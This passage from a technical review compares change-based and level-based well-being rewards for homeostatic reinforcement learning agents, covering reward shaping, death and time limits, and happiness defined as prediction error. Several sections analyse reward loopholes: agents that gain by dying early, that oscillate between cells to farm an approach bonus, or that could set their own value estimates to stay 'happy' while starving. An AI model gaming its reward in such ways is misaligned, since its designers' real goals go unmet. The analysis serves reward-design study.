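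The 1999 paper also proves that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of addition can make the best policy worse at the original task in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore has no other safe choice.

A change reward is not quite of this form, because it lacks the γ. It splits into two parts:

W(next) − W(now) = [γW(next) − W(now)] + (1−γ)W(next).

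When the corridor agent drinks on step 2, its well-being W rises from −11 to −7, giving a reward of 4. At γ = 0.9, the bracketed term, γW(s′) − W(s), contributes 4.7 and the remaining term, (1−γ)W(s′), contributes −0.7. The bracketed term is a shaping term with W as its potential. It is the larger part of the reward on this step, but over an endless task its discounted sum is −W(0) under every policy. All of the incentive to stay well therefore comes from the remaining term, which rewards the agent for its level of well-being, scaled down by 1−γ.

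A designer who adds the missing γ, perhaps to make a change reward "properly" potential-based, defeats the reward's purpose. If the whole reward were γW(next) − W(now), every policy would be optimal, because an agent that ate regularly and one that let its stores run dry would both get a return of −W(0).

The opposite mistake is to add a plain change reward to a task score and assume that it only guides the agent, when it also adds a second objective. At γ = 0.99, each step contributes only a hundredth of W, but over an endless task these contributions add up to the full discounted average of W. In the corridor, W can range from −20 to 0, while the task is worth one point, so an agent trained on the combined reward would mostly pursue its own well-being. Whether that is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. Including the γ in the change reward would keep the task as the agent's only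 goal.

Even a correct shaping term can reward an agent at each step for staying in a bad state, which Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) examine in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. When the potential is negative, as −D is, an agent that stays where it is receives γΦ − Φ, which is positive. The corridor agent with W = −11 would receive 1.1 points per step for remaining hungry and thirsty, and more if it were worse off. Discounting cancels this out over an endless task, but a learning algorithm may respond to the rewards it receives in the meantime.

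Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran experiments in small grid worlds where the agent had to find the single opening in a barrier and reach a goal. The agent saw only the cells near it, and γ was 0.99. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. In one condition, where distance meant the shortest walkable path and the agent saw a 5 × 5 area, the agent never learned the task in 3 of 10 training runs. In those runs, it collected more undiscounted reward in episodes that ran out of time (2.51 to 2.77) than in episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). The cause of the failures is still unknown. The extra reward for running out of time seemed to explain them, but 2 of 10 runs still failed after 1 was added to the potential, which turned the small bonus for waiting into a small cost. All 10 runs without shaping succeeded, and the optimal policies were practically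 the same throughout.

### What an ending is worth

The results so far for endless tasks depend on the final value shrinking toward zero. When an episode ends, the final value does not shrink away, so rewarding the change in well-being is no longer equivalent to rewarding its level.

Under a change reward, ending an episode gives the same return as staying at the final well-being value forever, because constant well-being gives zero reward. Under a level reward, it gives the same return as staying at W = 0 forever. If W = −D, W = 0 is the ideal condition, so an agent that dies gets the same return from then on as one that stays perfectly fed, watered and rested.

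Suppose the corridor agent has built up its stores and now repeatedly drinks, walks to the bush, eats and walks back. Just after it drinks, it has 10 units of water and 7 of energy, so W = −3. The next two steps take W to −5 and then −7. Eating brings W back to −3, and the pattern repeats. This agent is doing well for one living in the corridor. At γ = 0.9, the discounted average of its future well-being is about −5.1 just after a meal or a drink and about −4.9 just before one.

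The table shows how much more reward the agent would receive by living on than by dying immediately, if it had the choice.

| Reward | Just after a meal or drink (W = −3) | Just before one (W = −7) |
|---|---|---|
| Level reward, W = −D | −50.7 | −48.6 |
| Level reward, W = 20 − D | +149.3 | +151.4 |
| Change reward, death leaves W as it was | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| Change reward, death sets W to −20 | +14.9 | +15.1 |

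With a negative level reward, the agent always gains by dying, and the sooner the better, because every further step brings a penalty, even if only a small one when life is good. Adding 20 to the well-being value, so that it runs from 0 to 20, reverses this preference. In an endless task the constant would make no difference, because it would add the same 200 points to every policy.

Under the change reward, whether the agent prefers to live or die depends on when it last ate or drank. It prefers to live just before a meal, when its condition is worse than its future average, and to die just after one, when its condition is better than that average. The change reward therefore still creates an incentive to die early, but for an agent that has just been satisfied instead of one that is suffering. An agent that is at its set point, and could stay there, would be indifferent, since its well-being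 cannot rise any further.

An agent that starves has low well-being when it dies, so the change reward has already penalized it for the decline. A sudden death brings no such penalty unless the designer specifies otherwise. If a wolf catches a deer that has just grazed, the deer has a full store of energy, and its return is the same as if it had stayed well fed forever.

The remedy is to give death a well-being value low enough that no living state has a lower one. In the corridor, that value must be −20 or below, because well-being is −20 when both stores are empty. With a value of −20, an agent that dies just after a meal receives −20 − (−3) = −17 on its last step. Karlsson's penalty of 5 for dying has the same effect, and it is more than large enough, because an animal whose happiness stays between about 0 and 1 can lose at most about 1 by living on.

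The values in the bottom row of the table are a tenth of those in the row for the raised level reward. Setting death at −20 under a change reward creates the same preferences as raising the level reward by 20 so that death falls at the bottom of its range. But a one-off penalty that works with a change reward can fail with a level reward. If the agent with W = −D received −20 once on dying, it would still choose to die, because living on would give it about −50. A level reward penalizes a bad condition again on every step, so a single penalty for dying has to be large enough to match all of those penalties combined, and the required size grows as γ approaches 1.

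The missing value for death may be part of the reason why the earlier homeostatic rewards failed in Kleve and Ferrari's mortal animats.

### Endings and shaping bonuses

A designer who uses shaping only as guidance has the opposite problem, because the agent's condition at the end should then make no difference. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that an episode of N steps with shaping has the return

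original return + γ^N Φ(final state) − Φ(start).

The agent cannot change Φ(start), but it can often choose where to finish. In Grześ's example, an agent is one step away from two exits. One gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent's starting potential is zero, so with shaping the first exit is worth 1000γ and the second is worth 100 + 10γ. If γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent gets more shaped reward by taking the first exit, even though that exit gives no reward without shaping.

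Grześ's condition is that the potential must be zero at whatever state an episode stops in. The last step then cancels everything the agent gained or lost from shaping along the way, so the exits are worth 0 and 100 again. A state needs zero potential only when the episode ends there, and an episode that passes through it can use its ordinary potential. Leaving out the shaping bonus on the last step, as Grześ had once proposed, does not work because the agent still keeps whatever potential it had built up one step earlier.

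When the potential is negative, that refund can give the agent a large reward at the moment of its death. If a designer uses W = −D as the potential and sets it to zero at death, an agent that dies with a drive of 11 receives a bonus of +11 on its last step. Its total over the episode is still correct, because the bonus only returns the penalties that led to that drive, or the low potential the agent started with.

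Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how this affects learning. In one of their grid worlds, the barrier was a strip of lava that ended the episode with a task score of zero if the agent stepped into it. With straight-line distance as the potential, stepping into lava halfway to the goal gave a shaping bonus of about 0.5, while the best available step towards the goal gave about 0.12. Stepping into lava was never optimal, because the bonuses added up to the same total whether an episode ended in lava or at the goal, and only reaching the goal gave a task score.

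Agents trained with shaping still died more often. With a 7 × 7 view, 22.5 per cent of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps ended in lava without shaping, compared with 53.3 per cent with the straight-line potential. With a 5 × 5 view, the figures were 18.7 and 58.2 per cent. The shortest-path potential also raised the death rate, to 28.9 and 43.0 per cent for the two views, although agents trained with it eventually learned the lava task better than those without shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted the rise in early deaths from the formula. Straight-line distance also draws agents towards the lava, so the refund is probably not the only cause. These agents were pursuing a goal and had no needs, but a designer who used −D as a potential would create the same kind of refund.

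Grześ's condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best policies stay the same whenever the agent's present action cannot affect the expected value of the two leftover terms, the discounted final potential minus the current one. Giving every ending the same non-zero potential does not generally meet this broader condition. With γ below 1, a final potential of 10 is worth more the sooner the episode ends, so the agent would have a reason to hurry, while a potential of −10 would give it a reason to delay.

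There is also a case for deliberately keeping a nonzero final potential. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) do this in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, for tasks in which only the goal gives a reward. If the final potential is always zero, all episodes from the same start that miss the goal have the same return, however close the agent came. With the final potentials kept, episodes that end nearer the goal get a higher return, but the best policy can change. They therefore train two learners on the same experience. One learns from the shaped rewards and chooses the actions during training. The other learns from the original rewards, and they keep its policy.

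Rewarding the change in well-being gives an agent partial credit for near misses. If two agents start in the same state and have the same history up to the last step, the one that ends the episode almost fully fed has a higher return than the one that ends it starving. The designer wants this for a need such as hunger, because being almost fed has value in itself.

### Time limits

Training episodes often end at a time limit, even though nothing has happened to the agent. Under a change reward, the agent's final well-being then counts as if it would last forever. Its weight is γ^(T−1), whereas an ordinary step at that time would have a weight of (1−γ)γ^(T−1). The last step therefore counts ten times as much as it should at γ = 0.9, and a hundred times as much at γ = 0.99.

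An agent that knows when the episode will end should therefore eat just before it does. The five-step walk in the corridor ends with a meal and has an undiscounted return of +2. If the episode had stopped after four steps, with the agent hungry at the bush, the return would have been −2. Without discounting, only the final condition would count, so an agent could go hungry for almost an entire episode without lowering its return, as long as it finished with full stores.

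A level reward does not overweight the last step. But with a hard time limit, neither reward gives the agent a reason to prepare for anything after the limit. For example, the agent would not spend its last step walking towards water that it could drink only one step later.

If the agent cannot observe how much time is left, the time limit makes its experience inconsistent. The same state is followed by more rewards in one episode and none in another, and the agent cannot detect why. The usual solution is to treat the limit as an interruption. The learning algorithm adds to the return its own estimate of what the agent would have earned from that point on. If the estimate is accurate, the episode counts as part of an endless task, and change and level rewards again favour the same policies.

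This also resolves an apparent conflict over shaping. Grześ requires a potential of zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set it to zero only at the goal and in lava, and used the ordinary potential when time ran out. If the algorithm treats the time limit as an ending, the leftover potential stays in the return and Grześ's condition applies. If it adds an estimate of future reward, the leftover cancels, because shaping lowers the value of every state by its potential and so lowers that estimate by exactly Φ. The choice made little difference in their experiments because the limit was 324 steps and 0.99³²⁴ is about 0.04, so at most 4 per cent of the largest potential could remain. In a five-step corridor with γ = 0.9, up to 59 per cent could remain.

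## Change and level rewards compared in trained agents

Two rewards that favour the same policies can still train different agents. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour after each batch of experience, using the rewards in that batch and rough estimates of later rewards, rather than comparing the returns of all possible policies. Training stops long before the estimates are exact.

### When the reward arrives

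Suppose two agents, each with W = −11, stand at the pool in the corridor. One drinks, the other stays still, and afterwards both take the same actions. The drink leaves the first agent 6 units better off, at −7 instead of −13, and this difference lasts as long as no store fills up or runs out.

Under a change reward, the two agents' rewards differ only on the step with the drink, where one receives +4 and the other −2. Under a level reward, they differ by 6 on that step and every later one. At γ = 0.9, the discounted total of these differences is 60, and only a tenth of it comes from the step with the drink. At γ = 0.99, the total is 600, and only a hundredth comes from that step.

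This would not harm an algorithm that used complete returns, because in an endless task the two returns differ only in scale and by a term fixed at the start. But most algorithms use a limited run of real rewards and estimate the rest. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, gives later rewards less and less weight and uses a second network, the *critic*, to estimate their total. Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran it with γ = 0.99 and a further factor of 0.95 per step. With those settings and a critic that still gives every state the same value, PPO would credit the drink with about a sixth of its true worth under a level reward and all of it under a change reward.

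This advantage depends on a body that responds at once. If a drink took ten steps to reach the water store, the change reward would arrive ten steps late and reward whatever the agent was doing then. Neither reward is given for walking to the pool, so the algorithm still has to learn that walking there leads to a drink.

### Offsets and first guesses

The corridor agent that alternates between the pool and the bush has a level return of −50.7 just after a meal or drink and −48.6 just before one. Its change returns at those two points are −2.1 and +2.1. A network that estimates level returns has to learn the shared value of about −50 accurately enough to distinguish a difference of about 2.

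Offsets like this also affect which actions an agent explores. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the return from each action in each state. If all estimates start equal, an action's estimate rises after the first try when the reward is greater than 1−γ times the starting value, and falls when the reward is smaller. An agent that favours the highest estimate will then repeat the action if its estimate rose, or avoid it if the estimate fell.

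If the estimates start at zero, only the sign of the reward determines whether an action looks better or worse than an untried one. Under the change reward, drinking at the pool (+4) looks better and staying put (−2) looks worse. Under a level reward of −D, both look worse (−7 and −13), so the agent tries something new, even after a drink. If the designer adds 20 to the level reward, both look better (+13 and +7), and the agent tends to repeat whichever it tried first.

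An agent with several needs cannot always try everything. As Yoshida and colleagues point out in their 2025 review, an agent that has found water has to keep using it while it explores for food.

Wiewiora proved in 2003 that adding a potential-based shaping term to the reward has the same effect on a Q-learner as leaving the reward unchanged and adding the potential to its initial estimates. A change reward is a level reward scaled by 1−γ, plus a shaping term with W as its potential. So in an endless task, a Q-learner that starts from zero under the change reward makes the same choices as one that starts from W under the scaled level reward. W is also what the scaled level reward would add up to if the agent's condition never changed again.

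The change reward thus gives the learner an initial guess that things will stay as they are, whereas a learner whose value estimates start at zero under a level reward of −D initially guesses that the agent will always be at its set point.

An agent's initial value estimates can determine whether it learns in the time available. Müller and Kudenko trained agents to cross a 25 × 25 grid and gave them the best possible guidance, a potential equal to the true value of each state. Agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had still not converged after 100,000 steps. Those that started at zero learned fast but took much longer to become stable. Starting 0.01 away from zero, so that the estimates were slightly pessimistic about the best actions, solved this delay.

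Designers cannot easily choose the initial estimates of a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding a constant to the potential changes the reward on every ordinary step by a fixed amount without changing which states the potential favors. This causes a problem at the end of an episode, where the potential has to be zero. If every step gives a reward of −1 and γ = 0.99, a constant of −100 cancels that penalty on each ordinary step. But the agent then receives an extra 100 points on the last step, whether it has reached the goal or fallen into a pit.

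They also describe a flaw that no shift removes. Because the shaping formula includes γ, a small change can earn a reward with the wrong sign, whereas a plain change reward always has the same sign as the change. If −D is the potential and the corridor agent falls from −11 to −12, the shaping term at γ = 0.9 is 0.9 × (−12) + 11 = +0.2, so the agent gets a small reward for getting worse.

### Same best policy, different agents

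Khabibullaev and Dandekar showed how large these effects can be in grid-world experiments. They ran PPO 160 times for 3 million steps each, with ten runs for every combination of reward, barrier and field of view. The map changed with every episode and the agents had no memory. For a given barrier and field of view, only the reward differed. The table gives the average success rate over training.

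| Barrier and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Bonus for approach only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not run |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not run |

In the lava task with the larger view, agents trained without shaping failed mostly because they could not find the opening. By the end of training, the agent had not crossed the line of lava in 88 per cent of the episodes that ran out of time. The shortest-path potential led agents through the opening and helped with both views. The straight-line potential, which ignores the barrier, gave no clear benefit. In the wall task, shaping had little room to improve results, and with the small view the straight-line potential made learning worse. The 0.65 for the shortest-path potential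 is an average over seven runs in which the agent learned well and three in which it never learned.

The right-hand column shows results for a reward that is not potential-based, which rewarded agents for getting closer to the goal but did not penalise them for moving away. In 20 runs, no agent learned either task. Stepping back and forth between two cells earned about 2 points of discounted reward, roughly as much as reaching the goal. Lava ended 7.7 per cent of these agents' early episodes, compared with 22.5 per cent without shaping. Rewarding rises in well-being while ignoring falls would create the same loophole.

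The large shaping bonus for stepping into lava also shows how a learner can be misled by a reward that the best policy would ignore. Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove that the bonus would cancel if the critic's estimates already accounted for the shaping. An untrained critic's estimates do not, so the fatal step appears worthwhile early in training.

A narrow view might prolong this, because the potential depends on where the agent is on the whole map, while the critic's input covers only the few cells around the agent. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest this as one possible cause of the runs that never learned, but their planned test found no sign that the size of the view changed the benefit of shaping.

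None of these agents had needs, and all the potentials included the γ that a change reward leaves out. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether change or level rewards train better agents. They do show that a guarantee about best policies is a poor predictor of what an agent will have learned after 3 million steps.

### Homeostatic rewards in simulated bodies

Few experiments have trained agents on rival homeostatic rewards. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared reward definitions from previous studies using an agent that controlled a simulated body through continuous motor commands, which is much harder than picking from a short list of moves. The change reward, defined as the difference of the drive, performed best.

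Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, also set out to scale the method up from earlier work, which had mostly dealt with discrete actions and one to three discrete internal states. They again compared several reward definitions, and Keramati and Gutkin's difference-based reward was again the most effective. Because the studies share researchers and an approach, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

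Such a ranking also doesn't show why one reward did better than another. A reward could do worse because it spreads credit over too many steps, or because its offset suits the network's starting estimates badly. A designer could fix the second problem by adding a constant to the reward. Yoshida (2018) used a third kind of reward, derived from the probability of survival, and agents trained on it learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their internal variables stable.

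In later work, the group assumed the change reward and studied what agents would learn from it. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) justify this choice in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* by citing the group's earlier paper, *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (2024), which found that this reward achieves homeostasis and has computational advantages. The group has also applied the approach to robots in *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis* (2024).

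The agent in the nutrition study is a simulated four-legged animal with eight joints, in a walled field with ten red and ten blue food balls. It needs two nutrients, red and blue, each with a set point of 0. It senses both nutrient levels, its own posture and the distance to nearby food. Twenty times a second, a network sets the torque on every joint. If either nutrient level rises or falls more than 1 unit from its set point, the animal dies and the episode ends.

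The drive is the sum of the squared deviations, and the reward is 100 times its decrease. Each nutrient falls by 0.00015 per step, and a ball adds 0.1, enough to offset about 33 seconds of decline. If one nutrient is half a unit short and the other is at its set point, a ball of the right colour gives a reward of 100 × (0.25 − 0.16) = 9, while a step without food gives about −0.015. The reward is close to zero nearly all the time and jumps when the animal eats. A level reward on the same scale would be about −25 on every step before the meal and −16 on every step after it.

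The reward had no term for walking, turning or approaching food, but the animal learned all three because it could not restore its nutrients without them. The reward was not purely internal, because Yoshida and colleagues added small penalties for tilting the torso and using force to make training easier. Training took 500 rounds of up to 300,000 steps each, or as much as 87 days of simulated time in total, so the result does not show whether an animal could learn to walk this way in one lifetime.

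They then froze the networks and tested the animals with a procedure biologists use on real ones. Every ball now held the same fixed mixture of nutrients, so an animal could not get enough of one without overeating the other. Over 400 simulated seconds, animals with the original metabolism ended up near the intake closest to their ideal. Animals whose metabolism could turn a surplus of one nutrient into the other accepted an excess of one equal to their shortfall in the other. Researchers have observed both patterns in locusts. Both groups had the same reward formula, so the difference came from their metabolism.

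When the food was mostly red nutrient, animals with the original metabolism did not match the predictions and ate too much red. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the animals were short of blue and kept collecting blue balls, which had supplied blue nutrient during training, while their surplus of red grew. The reward function would have penalised much of that eating, but the networks were frozen and could no longer learn from the penalty. The averages include only animals that survived the whole test.

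*Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* extends the list of behaviours to fighting enemies and building shelters in the survival game Crafter.

How quickly such agents learn depends on their design as well as their reward, and the best reward may differ between designs. Berwian, Cohen and colleagues (2022) gave agents drive-based rewards and compared a single deep Q-network for all needs with a network that had a separate Q-learner for each need. The separate learners reached homeostasis faster. In the 2023 study, Yoshida and colleagues sped up learning by adding an attention mechanism that helped the agent switch behaviour according to its internal condition.

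### Adapting after training ends

The four-legged animals could not correct their habits once their networks were frozen. Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, tested whether training on a change reward can teach agents to adapt to new conditions without further training.

The agent has one need, energy, and four actions. It can rest or try one of three places. Only one place has food, which the agent gets nine times out of ten when it tries there, and on each step there is a 1 per cent chance that the food moves. Energy has a set point of 0, falls by 0.05 per step and rises by 0.12 with each meal. The agent dies if its energy gets a full unit above or below the set point. Starting from the set point, it would starve in 20 steps without food, or die of overeating in about 17 if it chose the right place on every step. To survive for the maximum of 2,000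 steps, it has to eat on about 42 per cent of them and find the food again about 20 times.

The agent cannot observe where the food is, but it can infer this from changes in its energy level. Its energy rises by 0.07 if its last choice brought food and falls by 0.05 if it did not. To use this information, the agent has to know what it last did and remember what happened. Yoshida gave it a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and fed in its energy level and previous action.

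These agents survived longer than agents that received only their energy level. The energy-only agents lasted only when the food happened to stay in one place. In an example run, an agent that received its previous action and its last four energy readings changed its choices when the food moved and kept its energy under control. Four readings worked better than only the latest one. An agent that also received the reward as an input learned most efficiently and quickly reached the full 2,000 steps.

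Yoshida did not train any agents on a level reward, so the experiment shows that a change reward is enough for this kind of adaptation, but not whether another reward would work as well. The result seems to depend more on what the agent observes than on which reward it gets, because an agent rewarded for its energy level could use the same readings to find the food.

### What a decisive comparison would need

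A cleaner experiment would train the same body in three setups: on the change reward, on the level reward scaled by 1−γ, and on that scaled reward with the critic's estimates starting at W. In Q-learning with a table of estimates, the first and third setups must produce the same behaviour in an endless task. If they also did so with neural networks, the advantage of the change reward would come from better initial estimates. The experiment would also have to track how the software alters rewards before the algorithm uses them. Khabibullaev and Dandekar, for example, used a common tool that rescales rewards automatically, which could remove some of the difference in scale between change and level rewards.

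The two rewards are harder to compare when the agent can die. If death ends the episode, a level reward of −D can make early death the best policy, so the two rewards no longer have the same best policies. An agent trained on the change reward might then do better for reasons unrelated to how easy that reward is to learn from.

Yoshida's agents die only when a need is a full unit from its set point, and by then the change reward has penalised the whole decline. This may be why they managed without a separate penalty for death. The same comparison could give a different result if agents could die suddenly, for example when attacked by a predator.

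## Well-being measured against expectation and habit

A change reward counts an improvement only once. If an agent's well-being rises from −10 to 0 and stays there, the agent receives a reward of 10 on the first step and nothing after that. People get used to improvements more slowly, a process psychologists call *habituation*. *Greater Happiness for a Greater Number* lists several theories of why people's happiness tends to stay level. One is that happiness has a set point, at about 7.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Another, the *hedonic treadmill*, is that people judge what they have against what they want, and want more as their lives improve.

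A designer can build similar habits into an agent by changing the *reference point*, the value subtracted from the latest result to calculate the reward. The reference point could be a running average of past well-being, the agent's own prediction, or an *aspiration level*, a standard that results must reach for the reward to be positive.

### Slow habituation and rising standards

Let A be a running average that moves a fraction β of the way towards the latest well-being value after each step. The reward is the new value of W minus the old value of A. If β = 1, A is simply the previous value, which gives the change reward. If β = 0, A never changes, which gives a level reward with a constant subtracted. With β = 0.1, the agent whose well-being rises from −10 to 0 and stays there receives rewards of 10, then 9, then 8.1, with the reward continuing to shrink as it gets used to its new condition.

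This slower habituation does not change which policies are best in an endless task, as long as well-being stays within a fixed range. Each value W(t) counts in the agent's favour on step t and against it later, as part of the average. When these weights are added up, every W(t) counts

(1−γ) / (1 − γ(1−β))

times as much as it does under a level reward. The factor is the same for every step, so it cannot change the ranking of policies. At γ = 0.9 and β = 0.1 it is about 0.53. The agent does have to observe A, because the same meal earns less when the average is high.

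Suppose instead that the reference point is the best well-being the agent has ever had, so it can rise but never fall. An agent whose well-being rises from 5 to 10 for one step and then returns to 5 permanently receives a reward of 5, then −5 on every later step. At γ = 0.9 its return is −40, while an agent that stays at 5 gets 0. An agent that maximizes this reward will therefore refuse such short-lived improvements.

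### Happiness as a prediction error

Daswani and Leike take the agent's own expectation as the reference point. They define happiness as

r + γV̂(next) − V̂(now),

where r is the reward on this step and V̂ is the agent's current estimate of its future return. This quantity is the *temporal-difference error*, which many learning algorithms use to correct their estimates.

They split happiness into two parts. The *payout* is the reward minus the reward the agent expected. The *good news* is the agent's new estimate of later rewards minus the estimate it expected to have, with the difference discounted by γ. In their example, Mary is at ease on an aeroplane when a flight attendant gives her a free drink. The intercom then announces that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the news is so bad that her happiness is negative. If she had already expected a crash, the announcement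 would change little and the drink would leave her happy.

Once an agent knows its environment, its expected happiness is zero. In the corridor, an agent that alternates between the pool and the bush earns a change reward of 4 when it drinks. Its expected return is 2.14 just before the drink and −2.07 just after. Its happiness is therefore 4 − 0.9 × 2.07 − 2.14, which is zero apart from rounding. An agent whose estimates are all still zero has a happiness of 4 for the same drink. The change reward is 4 in both cases because it depends on the agent's condition, not on what the agent has learned to predict.

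The zero result holds for every policy, provided the agent's estimates are correct for the policy it follows. An agent that correctly expects to starve has the same expected happiness as one that correctly expects to eat. Daswani and Leike also prove that expected happiness is zero or below when an agent's estimates describe the best policy but it follows a worse one, for example by taking random actions to explore.

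Daswani and Leike tested the definition on data from a smartphone game in which people chose between sure payments and gambles and regularly rated their happiness. For the 17,658 players analyzed, the average correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.56. A model that equated happiness with accumulated reward did about as well, at 0.59. They call the result inconclusive. Expected rewards in the game were close to zero, so the two models made similar predictions.

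### Using the prediction error as the reward

If the agent's estimates V̂ were frozen, rewarding its happiness would not change the best policies in an endless task, because the extra terms, γV̂(next) − V̂(now), would be a shaping bonus with V̂ as its potential.

But a learning agent keeps revising its estimates. It may enter a state with a high estimate, which adds to its happiness, and lower that estimate before its next action, which reduces the amount subtracted. The two terms then no longer cancel, leaving the agent with a net gain. So an agent would gain reward by raising its estimate of a state before it arrives and lowering it once it is there.

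An agent that could set its own estimates would have an even easier method. Daswani and Leike point out that it could fix them all low enough to make its happiness positive on every step. With every estimate fixed at −21 and γ = 0.9, the agent's happiness on each step is the reward plus 2.1. The worst change reward in the corridor is −2, so its happiness is at least 0.1 even while it starves. Equal estimates also give it no reason to prefer any action. Daswani and Leike conclude that an agent trying to maximise its own happiness "is no longer a reinforcement learner".

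Low expectations do not reliably produce happiness. In another of their examples, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or take a reward of −1 to reach a state that gives 2 on every step. A pessimistic agent never moves, and its happiness stays at zero. An optimistic agent is unhappy for one step, then happy until its estimates rise to match the higher rewards.

### Expectation and comparison in grid worlds

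In 2022 Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested whether expectations and aspirations can help an agent learn a task. They kept the task score r and trained agents on

w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ).

Here Q is the agent's current estimate of the return from the action it took, and ρ is an aspiration level that the designer sets. The three weights lie between 0 and 1. The expectation term omits the agent's new estimate of future reward, so it differs from happiness as Daswani and Leike define it.

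Their agents were Q-learners in grid worlds with walls, where food gave 1 point, poison took away 1 point, and "sinkholes" were hard to leave. In one version, the agent could stay at the food after finding it. In another, reaching the food moved the agent to a random cell. In a third, the food moved every 1,250 steps. The fourth was like the second but with a larger grid. For each kind of reward, Dubey and colleagues searched for the best weights, aspiration level, learning rate and amount of random exploration. The table gives the average task score over 100 worlds.

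| World and lifetime | Task score only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, agent can stay at food (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| 7 × 7, agent moved after eating (12,500) | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| 7 × 7, food moves (5,000) | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| 13 × 13, agent moved after eating (12,500) | low | low | 103 | 130 |

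Comparison encourages exploration in the same way a negative level reward does. With an aspiration level of 0.95, an empty cell gives a reward of −0.95, so cells the agent has tried soon look worse than untried ones. An agent trained on the task score gets 0 in every empty cell and wanders at random until it finds the food.

In an endless task, a fixed aspiration level subtracts the same constant from every reward, so it affects only learning. For a Q-learner with a table of estimates, subtracting ρ from every reward has the same effect on behaviour as starting every estimate at ρ/(1−γ) instead of zero. With ρ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, that starting value is 90. Dubey and colleagues report that comparison cannot be reduced to such optimistic starting estimates. That may be true for the starting values they tried, or for aspiration levels that change, but it cannot be true in general for a fixed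 level.

Collecting the terms in the learning rule shows that an agent with weight w₂ on expectation learns exactly like an ordinary Q-learner with a discount factor of γ/(1+w₂), a learning rate 1+w₂ times as high, and rescaled rewards. In the world with moving food, the best expectation-only agent had w₂ = 0.9, which turns a discount factor of 0.99 into 0.52. Dubey and colleagues used 0.99 for every agent and list the interaction with discounting as a question for later work. An ordinary agent with the lower discount factor and the faster learning rate would have matched the expectation-only agent, so that part of the gain does not depend on including expectation in the reward.

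Lower estimates help when the food moves. An agent that stays at the food eventually values that cell at 100 under the task score, at 5 with an aspiration level of 0.95, and at 1.04 with the expectation term as well (both weights at 1). When the food disappears, the first two estimates begin to fall at the same speed, but the first starts twenty times as high. The third starts lowest and falls twice as fast, so that agent leaves first to search elsewhere.

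### When aspirations are too high

In the larger grid, some comparison-only agents began to avoid food. Eating sent them back to places they had visited many times, and every visit had lowered the estimates for those places. In a simplified version of this world, an agent next to the food took three steps to reach it instead of one. The expectation term, which limits how far the estimates can fall, raised the average score in the simplified world from 132 to 145. Lowering the aspiration level by 10 per cent halfway through the agent's life also raised the average to 145.

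This aversion was a fault in learning, because the reward still favoured the shortest route to the food. Dubey and colleagues reproduced it in a row of four cells by setting the aspiration level to 0.6, three times its best value. The agent had learned the right actions by step 20, lost some of them by step 60, and recovered them all by step 100.

Setting the level too low is also harmful. With ρ = −0.1, every empty cell gives a reward of 0.1, and the agent will probably settle down without ever finding food.

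They studied moving aspirations in a simpler task, a choice among ten options with noisy payoffs. The best option gave 1 point on average and the others between −1 and 0.9. Over 5,000 choices, an agent with a fixed aspiration level of 3.5 collected 4,649 points, compared with 4,384 for an agent trained on the task score. The fixed-aspiration agent needed no random exploration, whereas the other agent chose at random one time in ten. Raising the aspiration level in stages from 2 to 3.5 over the first 200 choices increased its total to 4,796. A standard exploration method, which adds a bonus for options the agent has tried less often, collected 4,876.

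When the ten options were nearly equal, comparing payoffs with a fixed aspiration level did not help. The ordinary agent collected 4,792 points, and the agent with the aspiration level collected 4,786. But because its aspiration level was 3.5, its average payoff of about 0.96 became an average reward of about −2.5. Dubey and colleagues treat this reward as the agent's momentary happiness and compare the result to the "paradox of choice", in which more options make people less satisfied.

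In another version, the payoffs drifted at random throughout the agent's life. The best-performing agent started with an aspiration level of 1.5 and raised it by 0.005 after every choice. It collected 34,609 points, compared with 32,220 for the ordinary agent and 30,880 for one with a fixed aspiration level. By the end, its aspiration level was about 26.5, while its average payoff over the whole run was 6.9. Although this agent scored highest, its reward kept falling, and in that sense it grew less and less happy.

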